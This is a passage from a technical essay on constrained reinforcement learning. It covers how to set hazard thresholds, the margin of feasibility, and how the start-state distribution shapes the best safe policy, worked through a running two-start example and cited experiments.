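In the running example, with its original two routes from each start, this range is 0.01 to 0.05 for A and 0.10 to 0.20 for B. The ranges do not overlap, so no single threshold is both feasible and binding for each start taken separately.

| Threshold | Every episode starts at A | Every episode starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | infeasible | infeasible |
| 0.03 | binding | infeasible |
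| 0.07 | no effect | infeasible |
| 0.15 | no effect | binding |
| 0.25 | no effect | no effect |

A designer who knew only A might reasonably choose 0.03, and would find out at B that no policy qualifies. Raising the threshold to 0.10 makes it feasible from both starts, but the agent at A may then always take the fast route. (A cap on the average over a mixture of starts has a usable range of its own.)

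### Finding the minimal hazard

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, finding the range takes little more than solving two ordinary MDPs. Minimising cost alone gives $h^*(s)$, as in the first pass of the safety-first method. Maximising reward, with hazard used only to break ties, gives $h_r(s)$. The designer can then check a proposed threshold before training starts.

Without a model, the designer has to estimate hazards from experience. If a policy has hazard probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all end safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest hazard that is still compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a clean record:

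$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

About 300 runs without a hazard support an upper bound of about 0.01 on the probability of a hazard per run, and about 3,000 support a bound of 0.001. If the tolerable probability is one in a million, the designer needs about three million such runs, which is rarely practical outside a simulator.

These runs measure one policy, and its hazard is an upper bound on the minimal hazard. One policy that meets a threshold is enough to show that the threshold is feasible, but to show that it is infeasible, the designer has to rule out every policy. If an agent at B has only ever tried the fast route, the designer sees a hazard of 0.20 and may conclude that a threshold of 0.15 is infeasible, when in fact the agent hasn't found the safe route.

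Searching for the safest policy also makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the designer tests ten policies for 100 runs each and keeps one with a clean record. If all ten have a true hazard of 0.03, the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 39 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for any particular policy. To allow for ten attempts, the designer should use a bound of about $5.3/n$ instead of $3/n$, or test the chosen policy again on fresh runs.

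Learned estimates can have a similar bias. Gao and colleagues traced the underestimation of cost to the step in which an agent minimises over noisy estimates, and searching for a minimal hazard is that same step. If the agent estimates the minimal hazard from B as 0.09 when it is really 0.10, a threshold set at the estimate will be infeasible.

### Why a small margin makes learning harder

A threshold just above the minimal hazard is feasible, but an agent may need much experience to meet it reliably. The gap between the threshold and the minimal hazard, $\zeta = d - h^*(s)$, is called the margin of feasibility, or the Slater constant. At A, a threshold of 0.03 leaves a margin of 0.02.

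Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove how many episodes are enough for an agent that starts without knowing the transition probabilities. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, an episode has $H$ steps, and $K$ is the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

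$$\frac{K H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes if it may exceed the threshold by } \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{K H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2} \text{ if it may not exceed it at all.}$$

In both cases, the final policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under the cap, with high probability. Under the strict requirement, halving the margin quadruples the bound on the number of episodes. Lowering the threshold at A from 0.03 to 0.011 cuts the margin from 0.02 to 0.001 and multiplies the bound by 400.

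A rough argument explains the extra factor. To be sure of staying within $d$, the agent must aim for a slightly lower cap, $d - \Delta$, to allow for errors in its estimates. Lowering the cap reduces reward by about $\Delta$ times the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier can be as large as $H/\zeta$, because no policy can earn more than $H$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$ in reward, the agent must keep $\Delta$ to about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Estimating cost to that precision takes about $KH^3/\Delta^2$ episodes, which gives the strict bound.

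This is a worst case, and the multiplier does not always grow as the margin shrinks. At A it stays at 150 for every threshold between 0.01 and 0.05. Even there, $\Delta$ cannot exceed the margin, because the lowered cap would then be infeasible. A very small margin therefore still requires very precise estimates.

No algorithm can remove the dependence on $\zeta$ in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that some discounted problems need a number of samples proportional to $1/\zeta^2$ under the strict requirement, even if the learner can sample any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with the same factor for long-run averages.

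The relaxed requirement avoids the dependence on $\zeta$, but the permitted error matters more when the threshold is small. With a threshold of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the agent may reach twice the intended hazard. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 limits the excess to a tenth of the threshold but requires a hundred times as many episodes.

There is also a circularity, because the algorithm of Liu and colleagues takes $\zeta$ as an input, and anyone who knows both $d$ and $\zeta$ can find the minimal hazard by subtraction. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that the margin is hard to estimate in practice but that any positive lower bound on it is enough, though using one requires more samples. A single well-tested safe policy can provide that lower bound, so the designer doesn't need to know the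 minimal hazard exactly. For example, if a designer at A has a policy with a proven hazard of at most 0.02 and a threshold of 0.03, a margin of 0.01 is safe to assume. The true margin is 0.02, so assuming 0.01 quadruples the bound on the number of episodes.

### One threshold across several tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) reports an experiment that gives an idea of the harm a badly placed threshold does. The experiment used six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to the Safety Gym environments. In three locomotion tasks, a simulated body runs as fast as it can, with a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit. In three navigation tasks, Goal, Push and Button, a robot must reach a place, push an object or press the right button, with a cost of 1 for each collision in an episode of 1,000 time steps. As in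 Safety Gym, the thresholds limit the expected counts of these events.

They compared four methods. PPO-Lag, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, received the true costs and served as a benchmark. The other three, PbCRL (their own method), RLSF and PPO-BT, had to learn the constraint from feedback. In the main experiment, the threshold was 5 for locomotion, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They then repeated the comparison with a threshold of 20 for every task. The table gives the average return (total reward) and true cost on the two hardest tasks.

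| Task and threshold | PPO-Lag: return / cost | PbCRL: return / cost | RLSF: return / cost | PPO-BT: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 4.09 / 41.85 |
| Push, 20 | 1.81 / 19.82 | 1.77 / 20.66 | 0.73 / 14.42 | 1.90 / 28.21 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 | 9.01 / 50.78 |
| Button, 20 | 2.62 / 18.50 | 1.78 / 19.10 | −2.73 / 3.37 | 1.97 / 25.72 |

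At a threshold of 20, PPO-Lag's average cost was below the limit on both tasks, but it kept only 38 per cent of its return on Push and 29 per cent on Button. Li and colleagues describe the returns at this threshold as a collapse to near zero, and cite the experiment as confirmation that tight uniform limits make complex tasks infeasible. The loss of reward is large, but "infeasible" is too strong, because PPO-Lag met the threshold on both tasks.

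They also say that loose limits have no effect on simple tasks, but the uniform threshold of 20 was probably still binding on the locomotion tasks. It was four times the original threshold, and PPO-Lag's cost rose from about 5 to about 20. If the cap had no effect, there would be no reason for the cost to settle so close to it. Return rose by 7 per cent, 6 per cent and less than 1 per cent on the three tasks, which is too little to justify four times as many steps over the speed limit. As far as the figures show, a threshold of 20 was in the usable range for all six tasks but a questionable choice for five of them. Knowing the usable range lets a designer rule out useless thresholds, but the designer still has to know how reward changes within it.

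The experiment is limited as evidence because the results for the uniform threshold include no measure of spread, and nobody would expect one number to suit both speeding and collisions. Li and colleagues raised the thresholds with the difficulty of the task, which is standard practice and makes algorithms easier to compare. It would be an odd safety standard, since it allows twice as many collisions in Button as in Goal because Button is harder.

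Brahmanage and Kumar report similar results for a comparable button-pressing task, in which agents learned from recorded data. The methods whose average cost stayed within the threshold earned normalised rewards between 0.04 and 0.16, while the two that exceeded it earned 0.53 and 0.68.

### Learning the threshold from people or the environment

People may be able to recognise unacceptable behaviour even when designers find it hard to name a threshold. PbCRL learns from labels that mark episodes as safe or unsafe and from comparisons between pairs of episodes. It fits a cost function whose threshold is always zero, so the designer doesn't have to specify the cost function or the threshold.

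A standard model of such comparisons tends to spread costs symmetrically around their average. Real costs often have a long upper tail, because one collision can lead to several more. The model then underestimates the average. PbCRL counters this by pushing the estimated cost of unsafe episodes well above zero. On Goal, where the true threshold was 20, PbCRL had a cost of 18.50, while PPO-BT, which uses the standard model, had a cost of 26.97.

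The method still depended on a threshold, however. In the robot experiments, a program generated the labels from the true cost and the true threshold, using 20,000 queries for each method, so the agent recovered a limit that someone had already set. Human judges would have to keep the limit in mind and apply it consistently. When Li and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the labels on Goal, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 to 82.8, slightly worse than the standard model's 79.6.

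*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) also learns from people's verdicts. In its example, a car may acceptably leave its lane at low speed to avoid a pothole, but not at high speed on a clear road. A fixed cost and threshold for time spent out of lane would miss this difference, though a person could accept or reject each drive. The method estimates how much each step reduces the chance that the episode is still acceptable, and multiplies these factors together. If three steps have factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the episode has an estimated 0.45 chance of being acceptable, and the third step accounts for most of the reduction.

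The designer must still choose how often episodes should be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 90 per cent and argue that such a rate is easier to set because it does not depend on the scale of the cost. But like any other threshold, it is useful only within a certain range. If judges in the running example reject exactly those episodes that end in the hazard, a 90 per cent rate caps the probability of the hazard at 0.10, which has no effect at A and leaves no margin at B.

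In other cases the environment may supply the threshold. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider a car that enters a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Their agent observes a noisy sample of the threshold at each step and averages the samples from a growing window of recent episodes. It can then tighten the estimated limit by an allowance for error to be cautious, or loosen it by the same amount to explore faster. They prove that with either choice, the total shortfall in reward and the total violation over $T$ episodes grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore falls by about a factor of ten when $T$ grows a hundredfold.

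This suits limits that the agent can observe, such as a posted speed limit, but it is unclear where an agent would observe samples of an acceptable probability of killing someone. The guarantees also assume that some policy meets the estimated threshold by some margin, which the algorithm uses to limit its multipliers. The algorithm can learn an unknown threshold, but someone still has to know that the threshold is achievable.

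### Choosing the threshold after training

A designer can also postpone choosing the threshold by training one policy that takes it as an input. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this input is the cost that the agent may still incur in the episode. The agent uses this budget and its past experience to adapt to new tasks.

Such a policy lets the designer try several thresholds and see how much reward each one gives up. In the running example, the designer would find that allowing an extra 0.01 of hazard adds 1.5 units of reward at A but only 0.6 at B, and that thresholds below 0.10 do not work at B. The designer lacked this information when the threshold had to be chosen in advance.

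*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind with a range of budgets in five simulated environments. Its method earned the highest return in four of them and mostly stayed within budget. The violations occurred at budgets near zero, where even a small residual cost was too much. The results do not show whether the cause was the minimal cost of the task or a limit of the learning method. A policy that accepts any threshold as an input can still fail to meet the one the designer chooses. The designer also needs a safe way to test thresholds, usually a simulator whose hazards resemble the real ones.

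### Minimal hazard plus slack

The designer can cap the avoidable hazard instead of the total hazard. The threshold is then $d(s) = h^*(s) + \kappa$, where the slack $\kappa$ is the extra hazard the agent may accept for more reward. With a slack of 0.02, the caps and best rewards are as follows.

| Start | Minimal hazard | Cap | Share of trips on the fast route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
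| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 50% | 7 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 20% | 5.2 |

This threshold is always feasible, and it binds at both starts if the slack is below 0.04, the width of A's range. The margin of feasibility equals the slack, so the designer knows the figure that the strict learning guarantees require. A slack proportional to the minimum would not work as well here, because a cap at twice the minimal hazard would be 0.02 at A and 0.20 at B, where it would have no effect.

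The method depends on a good estimate of $h^*(s)$. If the estimate for B is below 0.08 instead of the true 0.10, the cap falls below 0.10 and no policy can meet it. Overestimates give a looser limit to an agent that is bad at finding safe policies. If the best policy it has learned from A has a hazard of 0.05, the cap becomes 0.07 and the agent may always take the fast route.

A safety-first ranking depends on the same minimal hazard and is exposed to the same errors, but the algorithm computes the minimum, so the designer doesn't have to supply it. Shakerinava and colleagues see an advantage of expected utility theory in letting designers say what they want without describing how the environment works, which helps when the environment is complex or unknown. A ranking keeps this advantage, and the slack rule nearly does, since the designer chooses $\kappa$ and the algorithm computes the rest.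 Neither sets an upper limit on the hazard, so the agent would still go ahead from a start state where the minimum was 0.60.

### Infeasibility as a reason not to act

That last case is the strongest argument for a fixed threshold. If the people responsible will not accept a hazard above 0.06 per trip, an agent at B should not make the trip. A relative threshold obscures this because it allows a hazard of 0.12 at B, where even 0.10 is unacceptable. On this view, raising the threshold because no policy meets it defeats its purpose.

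Infeasibility is a useful signal only if someone notices it. When the model is known, solving a linear program shows at once that no solution exists, but training a learning agent does not. Suppose a multiplier method is used at B with a cap of 0.06 and a step size of 1,000. The agent soon settles on the safe route, its hazard stays 0.04 above the cap, and the multiplier rises by 40 every round without end. To an observer, this looks much like an agent that needs more training. The designer needs evidence that the minimal hazard is above 0.06 to tell that the cap is infeasible. People can state an acceptable threshold without knowing the minimal hazard, but they need to know it to recognise that the threshold cannot be met.

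Some methods give no signal when a threshold cannot be met. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats all policies that meet a constraint as equally good on it and ranks those that fail by how badly they violate it. If no policy meets the threshold, the agent minimises the cost, much as it does under the fallback of Lee and colleagues. The designer would have to add a warning for anyone to learn that this had happened.

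The agent must also be able to refuse to act. A delivery robot can stay in its depot, but a car moving at speed cannot opt out of the next ten seconds. Where refusal is possible, the model should include it as an action with its own hazard. Suppose that staying put has a hazard of 0.001 and earns nothing. The usable range then becomes 0.001 to 0.05 at A and 0.001 to 0.20 at B. The two ranges had a gap between them only because the agent had to travel. Any threshold from 0.001 up to 0.05 is now feasible and binding at both.

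If refusal is added as an ordinary action, however, refused trips lower the average hazard and so allow the policy to include dangerous ones. Under a cap of 0.06 at B, the best policy stays put about 70 per cent of the time and takes the fast route, with its hazard of 0.20, on the other 30 per cent. A designer who wants every trip that goes ahead to meet the limit has to decide separately whether to travel, by comparing the minimal hazard of travelling with 0.06 before the agent sets out.

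Published experiments cannot show how often a fixed threshold would work in practice, because researchers choose the thresholds themselves, often based on what their agents can achieve. In a better test, the people responsible for the harm, such as insurers or a hospital's safety board, would state an acceptable hazard for each of a range of real tasks before seeing what is achievable. Engineers would then estimate the range of usable thresholds from each start state. If most of the stated thresholds fell inside that range, designers could reasonably keep setting them in advance. If many fell below it, people who then cancelled the task would show that the fixed threshold was a real limit, while those who went ahead anyway would have been better served by a threshold relative to the minimal hazard.

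## How the start state changes the constraint and the best policy

An ordinary MDP has a uniformly optimal policy, meaning one that is best from every start state and therefore for every start distribution, so a designer can find it without knowing where episodes will begin. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, observe that textbooks leave the start distribution out of the definition of an MDP for this reason. They add that CMDPs do not in general have uniformly optimal policies, a result they credit to Kallenberg in 1983. Under a cap on expected cost, the designer has to know how often episodes begin in each state, because a policy that suits one start distribution may be unsafe or wasteful under another.

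*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that even in an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal for one start distribution can act badly in states its episodes never visit. This problem disappears if every state has some chance of being the start. In a CMDP, the best policy can still change with the start probabilities, even when they are all positive.

### A threshold of 0.09 on two starts

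Suppose the designer of the running example caps the average hazard at 0.09 and keeps the original two routes from each start. If a share $q$ of episodes begin at A, the average hazard is $0.10 - 0.09q$ when the agent always takes the safe route and $0.20 - 0.15q$ when it always takes the fast one. The table gives the best policy for four mixtures of starts.

| Starts at A | Lowest average hazard | Highest average hazard | Fast route from A | Fast route from B | Hazard from B | Average reward |
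|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.019 | 0.065 | always | always | 0.20 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.055 | 0.125 | always | 30% of trips | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 0.082 | 0.170 | always | never | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 0.091 | 0.185 | infeasible | infeasible | – | – |

When 90 per cent of episodes begin at A, the cap has no effect. When only 10 per cent do, even the safe routes average 0.091, so no policy can meet the cap. The cap can be met and still constrain the choice of policy only if the share of starts at A is at least 11 per cent and below about 73 per cent.

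With equal shares, the safe routes average 0.055, which leaves 0.035 of hazard to spend. The fast route adds 6 to the reward from either start, but it adds 0.04 to the hazard at A and 0.10 at B, so the agent should spend on A first. Half the episodes begin there, so always taking the fast route from A uses $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$. Always taking it from B would use $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$, and the remaining 0.015 pays for 30 per cent of that. The average reward is

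$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 10) = 7.9.$$

The hazard is 0.05 from A and 0.13 from B. If episodes start at A and B equally often, the average is 0.09, which meets the cap, but the hazard from B is over 40 per cent above it. When 90 per cent of episodes start at A, the hazard from B is more than twice the cap.

The routes from B have the same hazards and rewards in every row of the table, but the number of other episodes that begin at A determines whether the agent should take the fast route always, sometimes or never.

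A designer who misjudges the mixture of start states can therefore exceed the hazard cap or give up reward. If the designer expects 90 per cent of episodes to begin at A and only half do, the agent always takes the fast route and the average hazard is 0.125, well over the cap. If the designer expects half to begin at A and 90 per cent do, the average hazard is 0.058, which is under the cap, but the reward is 9.58 instead of 10.

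### The two-state example

Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a simple two-state example to prove that a CMDP may have no uniformly optimal policy. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0, or move right, which earns 1. In the right state, it can only stay, which also earns 1. The constraint is that a second reward must average at least 0. This reward is 0 for staying left, −1 for moving right and +1 for staying right. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

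Let $b$ be the share of episodes that begin on the left, and $p$ the probability that the agent stays there. The average reward is $1 - bp$, so the best $p$ is the lowest one that meets the constraint:

$$(1-b) - b(1-p) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{2b-1}{b}.$$

Episodes that start on the right add slack to the constraint, and moving right from the left state uses it up. If the fraction $b$ of episodes that start on the left is at most one half, there is enough slack for the agent to move right every time. If $b$ is above one half, the best policy stays left with probability $(2b-1)/b$.

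| Share of left starts, $b$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability of staying left | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1 |

Each value is uniquely optimal for its mixture, so no single stationary policy (one that applies the same rule at every step) is optimal for every start distribution. Memory wouldn't help, because only the first decision matters and the agent has no history when it makes it. To choose optimally for every mixture, the agent would have to know $b$.

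A hazard probability can't be negative, so it can't represent credit directly. But we can turn the second reward into a cost that can be read as a hazard probability by subtracting the reward from 1 and halving the result. The cost is then 0.5 for staying left, 1 for moving right and 0 for a start on the right, and the threshold is 0.5. The best $p$ is the same as before.

Ding and colleagues rework the example with a discount factor of 1/4. If 7/9 of episodes begin on the left, the best probability of staying there is 1/2, compared with 5/7 when only the first step counts. It is lower because an agent that moves right now earns second reward on later steps. Moving right at once has a total second reward of $-1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero or more when the discount factor is at least 1/2. In that case, always moving right meets the constraint from both starts and earns the most reward,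 so a uniformly optimal policy exists. One also exists in any CMDP where a policy that is uniformly optimal for reward alone is feasible from every start.

Start dependence also makes learning harder to analyse. Ding and colleagues explain that they had to develop a different convergence proof because they could not reuse those from games in which one policy is optimal in every state.

The best policy can also depend on the start state in problems without a cost cap. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies agents that do not know the transition probabilities exactly and plan for the worst case. It describes a case with two possible starts, where each start has an optimal stationary policy but no stationary policy is optimal from both. The agent can't choose the best action in one state without considering the others, because the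 uncertain probabilities in different states are linked, just as the shared budget links states in a CMDP.

### Bounds on the best reward under a new mixture

If the start distribution changes to $\mu$ after training, the designer needs to know whether the old policy is still good enough. The policy's cost and reward under $\mu$ are easy to find, because each is a weighted average of the values from individual start states. Finding $V^*(\mu)$, the best reward any feasible policy could achieve under $\mu$, is harder and normally means solving the CMDP again. Tercan and Ozay derive three upper bounds on $V^*(\mu)$.

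The duality bound uses the fact that every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. With costs in place of the rewards that Tercan and Ozay constrain, the dual of a CMDP with one cap is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\;\lambda \ge 0}\;& \sum_s \mu(s)\,W(s) + \lambda d\\
\text{subject to}\;& W(s) \ge r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s') \quad\text{for every } s, a.
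\end{aligned}$$

At the optimum, $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and $W(s)$ is the best total from $s$ for an agent that pays $\lambda$ per unit of cost. (If episodes never begin in a state or reach it, $W$ can be higher there.) The start distribution $\mu$ appears in the quantity to be minimised but not in the constraints. The solution for the old distribution therefore still satisfies the constraints under any new one. It may no longer give the minimum, but it can't give less, so

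$$V^*(\mu_{\text{new}}) \le \sum_s \mu_{\text{new}}(s)\,W(s) + \lambda d.$$

In the running example with equal shares, the multiplier is 60. This gives $W(A) = 10 - 60 \times 0.05 = 7$ and $W(B) = 4 - 60 \times 0.10 = -2$. If the share of starts at A changes to $q$, the bound is

$$7q - 2(1-q) + 60 \times 0.09 = 3.4 + 9q.$$

The bound is exact for any share from 20 to about 73 per cent, where the multiplier stays at 60. At 90 per cent it gives 11.5, but the best reward is 10. It still gives 4.3 at 10 per cent, where no policy is feasible. The designer can use the bound to show that a policy is close to the best, but has to check feasibility separately.

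The perturbation bound comes from treating a new start distribution as a change to one side of the balance equations in the original linear program. An earlier result on linear programs limits how far the optimal visit counts can move, in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, and this limits the change in reward. The method also gives a lower bound on the best reward, which presumably applies only where the new problem is feasible. When 10 per cent of episodes begin at A, the problem is infeasible and there is no best reward.

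The concavity bound relies on the fact that the best reward for a mixture of two start distributions is at least the same mixture of their separate best rewards. This holds because we can combine the visit counts of the two solutions in the same proportions and still meet the cap. Tercan and Ozay write the uniform distribution, in which every start is equally likely, as a mixture of the new distribution and single starts, then rearrange the inequality to bound the best reward under the new distribution. To calculate the bound, the designer must solve one CMDP for the uniform distribution and one for each state as the only start. At a threshold of 0.09, the running example has no such bound, because no policy is feasible from B alone.

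### Tests on random problems and a water pendulum

Tercan and Ozay tested the bounds on 100 random CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They solved each problem for a uniform start distribution, then drew 150 others at random and grouped them by total variation distance, the share of starts that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

They also tested a pendulum at the surface of water. The agent applies torque at the pivot to hold the pendulum upright, and the lower half of the swing is under water, where buoyancy cancels half of gravity. One constraint limits time under water, and the other limits energy, measured by the square of the torque. They divided angle and speed into 50 bins each, for 2,500 states, and allowed seven torque levels.

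The table gives the median gap between each bound and the true best reward, as a percentage of the true value.

| Problem and bound | Distance 0.25–0.5 | Distance 0.5–0.75 | Distance 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, duality | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Random, perturbation | 1.988 | 3.692 | 9.108 |
| Random, concavity | 9.006 | 18.703 | 61.241 |
| Pendulum, duality | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Pendulum, perturbation | 0.123 | 0.254 | 0.342 |

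The duality bound is by far the tightest and requires solving only one CMDP. Tercan and Ozay left the concavity bound out of the pendulum test because it would have required solving 2,501 CMDPs. All three bounds may look tighter on the random problems than they would on others. Each random problem kept about half of all possible transitions, so an agent could reach many states in one step and its start state would soon stop mattering. The figures are medians, so they don't show how loose a bound can become in a bad case.

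Tercan and Ozay also used the pendulum to test how well policies transfer between start distributions. They found the best policy for each of three distributions (mostly upright, mostly hanging down, and uniform). They then drew 100 random start distributions and measured each policy's hit rate, the share of distributions for which it met the constraints and came within 0.01 of the best reward. Estimating the hit rate with the duality bound took 0.03 seconds, while solving the CMDP again for every distribution took about 16 minutes.

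| Starts for which the policy was optimal | Hit rate from the bound | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly upright | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Mostly hanging down | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The policy tuned to upright starts exceeded the energy limit under most other start-state distributions. A pendulum that begins upright needs very little torque to stay there. Because the limit applies to average energy use, the policy could use a lot of torque in other positions, which it rarely reached, and still meet the limit. When episodes began in those positions, it used that torque regularly and exceeded the limit. The same thing happens in the running example when a designer expects 90 per cent of episodes to begin at A.

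The other two policies used less torque. Tercan and Ozay describe them as more broadly feasible but slightly further from the best reward. The hit rate is therefore a poor guide to safety, since a policy can miss either by breaching the constraints or by losing more than 0.01 in reward. The policy for hanging starts has a much lower hit rate than the one for upright starts, even though it is feasible under more distributions.

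Tercan and Ozay also considered every mixture of three of the distributions on which the policy for upright starts had failed. They put the policy's largest loss of reward across these mixtures between 0.24 and 0.29, at least 24 times the tolerance in the earlier test.

### Letting the policy depend on the start

One remedy is to solve a separate CMDP for each start and have the agent remember where it began. In the running example, this requires a threshold above 0.09, because no policy starting from B can meet a threshold of 0.09. With a threshold of 0.12, the agent always takes the fast route from A and takes it on 20 per cent of trips from B, and the constraint holds for every mixture of starts.

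Tercan and Ozay call such a policy optimal and robust for all start distributions. That is right if the policy must meet the cap for every mixture of start states, but it may not be the best policy for the actual mixture. When the start states are equally likely, it earns 7.6. A policy that only has to keep the average hazard at 0.12 can take the fast route on 90 per cent of trips from B and earn 9.7, though the hazard from B is then 0.19.

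Remembering the start matters when paths from different starts meet. Suppose trips begin at C or D and both pass through A. The path from C to A is harmless, the path from D to A has a hazard of 0.05, and the total hazard is capped at 0.07 from each start. An agent that began at C can always take the fast route from A, but one that began at D can take it only about 28 per cent of the time, because it has already run most of its permitted risk. An agent that doesn't remember its start has to behave the same way at A on every trip, so it can take the fast route only about 28 per cent of the time even on trips from C.

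This remedy requires a lot of computation, and Tercan and Ozay consider it intractable for large state spaces. For the pendulum, it would mean solving 2,500 CMDPs, and a policy that remembers its start state would have to cover up to 6.25 million combinations of start and current state.

### One policy with a cap at every start

A designer can instead require a single memoryless policy to meet the cap from every start. *Feasible Actor-Critic* imposes this requirement only at starts where the cap is achievable. This excludes, for instance, starts where a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

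The method uses a neural network that takes the state as input to learn a separate Lagrange multiplier for each start state. If the cap can't be met from a start state, its multiplier keeps growing, so a very high value suggests that the start state is infeasible. A designer couldn't use a single multiplier shared by all start states to identify which ones are likely to be infeasible.

If every start state is feasible, a policy that meets the cap from each of them also meets it on average, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* proves. Requiring the policy to meet the cap from every start therefore can't raise the best achievable reward. The paper also claims that, under further assumptions, its method's reward is at least as high as the reward under an average cap. When every start is feasible, both results can hold only if the two rewards are equal.

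Each start state needs its own multiplier because the reward given up for the same reduction in risk differs between starts. For example, a cap of 0.03 at A needs a multiplier of 150, while a cap of 0.12 at B needs 60. With a single penalty of 100, the agent would always take the fast route from A, which breaks the cap there, and always take the safe route from B, which is more cautious than the cap requires.

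But a network of multipliers is hard to train. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that an overshoot in one state's multiplier spreads to neighbouring states, so the agent becomes too cautious in safe states near a hazard. Later updates can also erase the penalty in a state that is still dangerous. Their method adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect at once, and trains the network towards a calculated target for each multiplier instead of adjusting its parameters directly. They report better safety and reward than earlier methods, with steadier training.

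This result does not cover the running example, because Zhang and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible outcome and set the limit at zero violations. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) also objects that a CMDP combines all starts in one average. It makes the same two assumptions. Training has to include the relevant starts. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) guarantees that its method finds the largest possible set of safe states, but only if the initial states cover that set.

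Chang's *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) avoids infeasible thresholds by taking them from a reference policy. The new policy's expected cost may not exceed the reference policy's from any start state, a requirement the reference policy itself meets. In each state, the method keeps only the actions that would not raise the expected cost if the agent followed the reference policy afterwards. Any policy that uses only these actions is feasible from every start state. The method then solves an ordinary MDP restricted to these actions, which gives a single policy that is the best of this group from every start state.

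The restriction can exclude better policies. Ignoring discounting, suppose the reference policy causes 5 units of wear on each of two steps, for a total of 10, and another policy causes 8 on the first step and 1 on the second, for a total of 9. The method evaluates the second policy's first action by assuming that the reference policy is used afterward. This gives $8 + 5 = 13$, which exceeds 10, so the method rejects the action even though the second policy causes less wear overall. Chang therefore guarantees only a lower bound on the best reward. Repeating the search from each new policy can improve the result, but it may stop at a local optimum. The designer also has to supply the reference policy, and the level of danger under that policy becomes the limit.

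### A range of start distributions

The designer can also require the policy to meet the threshold over a range of start distributions, rather than for just one or for all of them. Suppose that between 40 and 60 per cent of episodes begin at A and the threshold is again 0.09. Expected cost is linear in the start distribution, so the designer only has to check the threshold at the two ends of the range. The more restrictive end is 40 per cent, where the agent can take the fast route from B on one trip in six. If the shares turn out to be equal, the reward is 7.5, which is 0.4 less than under the policy designed for equal shares.

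Widening the range of start-state mixtures tightens the constraint. If the range includes every mixture, it includes the one in which all episodes begin at B. The constraint then caps the cost from every start state, and no policy can satisfy it at a threshold of 0.09.

Larger problems are also much harder to solve in this form. Each start distribution produces its own visit counts, but the same policy has to generate all of them, so the problem multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown visit counts and is no longer linear. Tercan and Ozay note that existing methods for robust CMDPs either solve problems of this kind or use heuristics that may stop at a local optimum. When transition probabilities are uncertain, the agent may also need to track the cost so far. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves that adding this cost to the state is enough for the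 problem it studies.

### When the average is the right target

All these remedies rest on the view that dependence on the start distribution is a fault. A defender of the average cap can reply that the designer asked for this dependence. An operator who must keep accidents to 90 in 1,000 trips, wherever they happen, should take risks where they bring the most reward. When the start states have equal shares of the trips, that means taking more risk on trips from B whenever the budget allows it. Limiting the hazard from B to 0.12 would prevent 5 accidents in 1,000 trips but lower the average reward from 7.9 to 7.6. An operator who considers 90 accidents acceptable has no reason to give up that reward.

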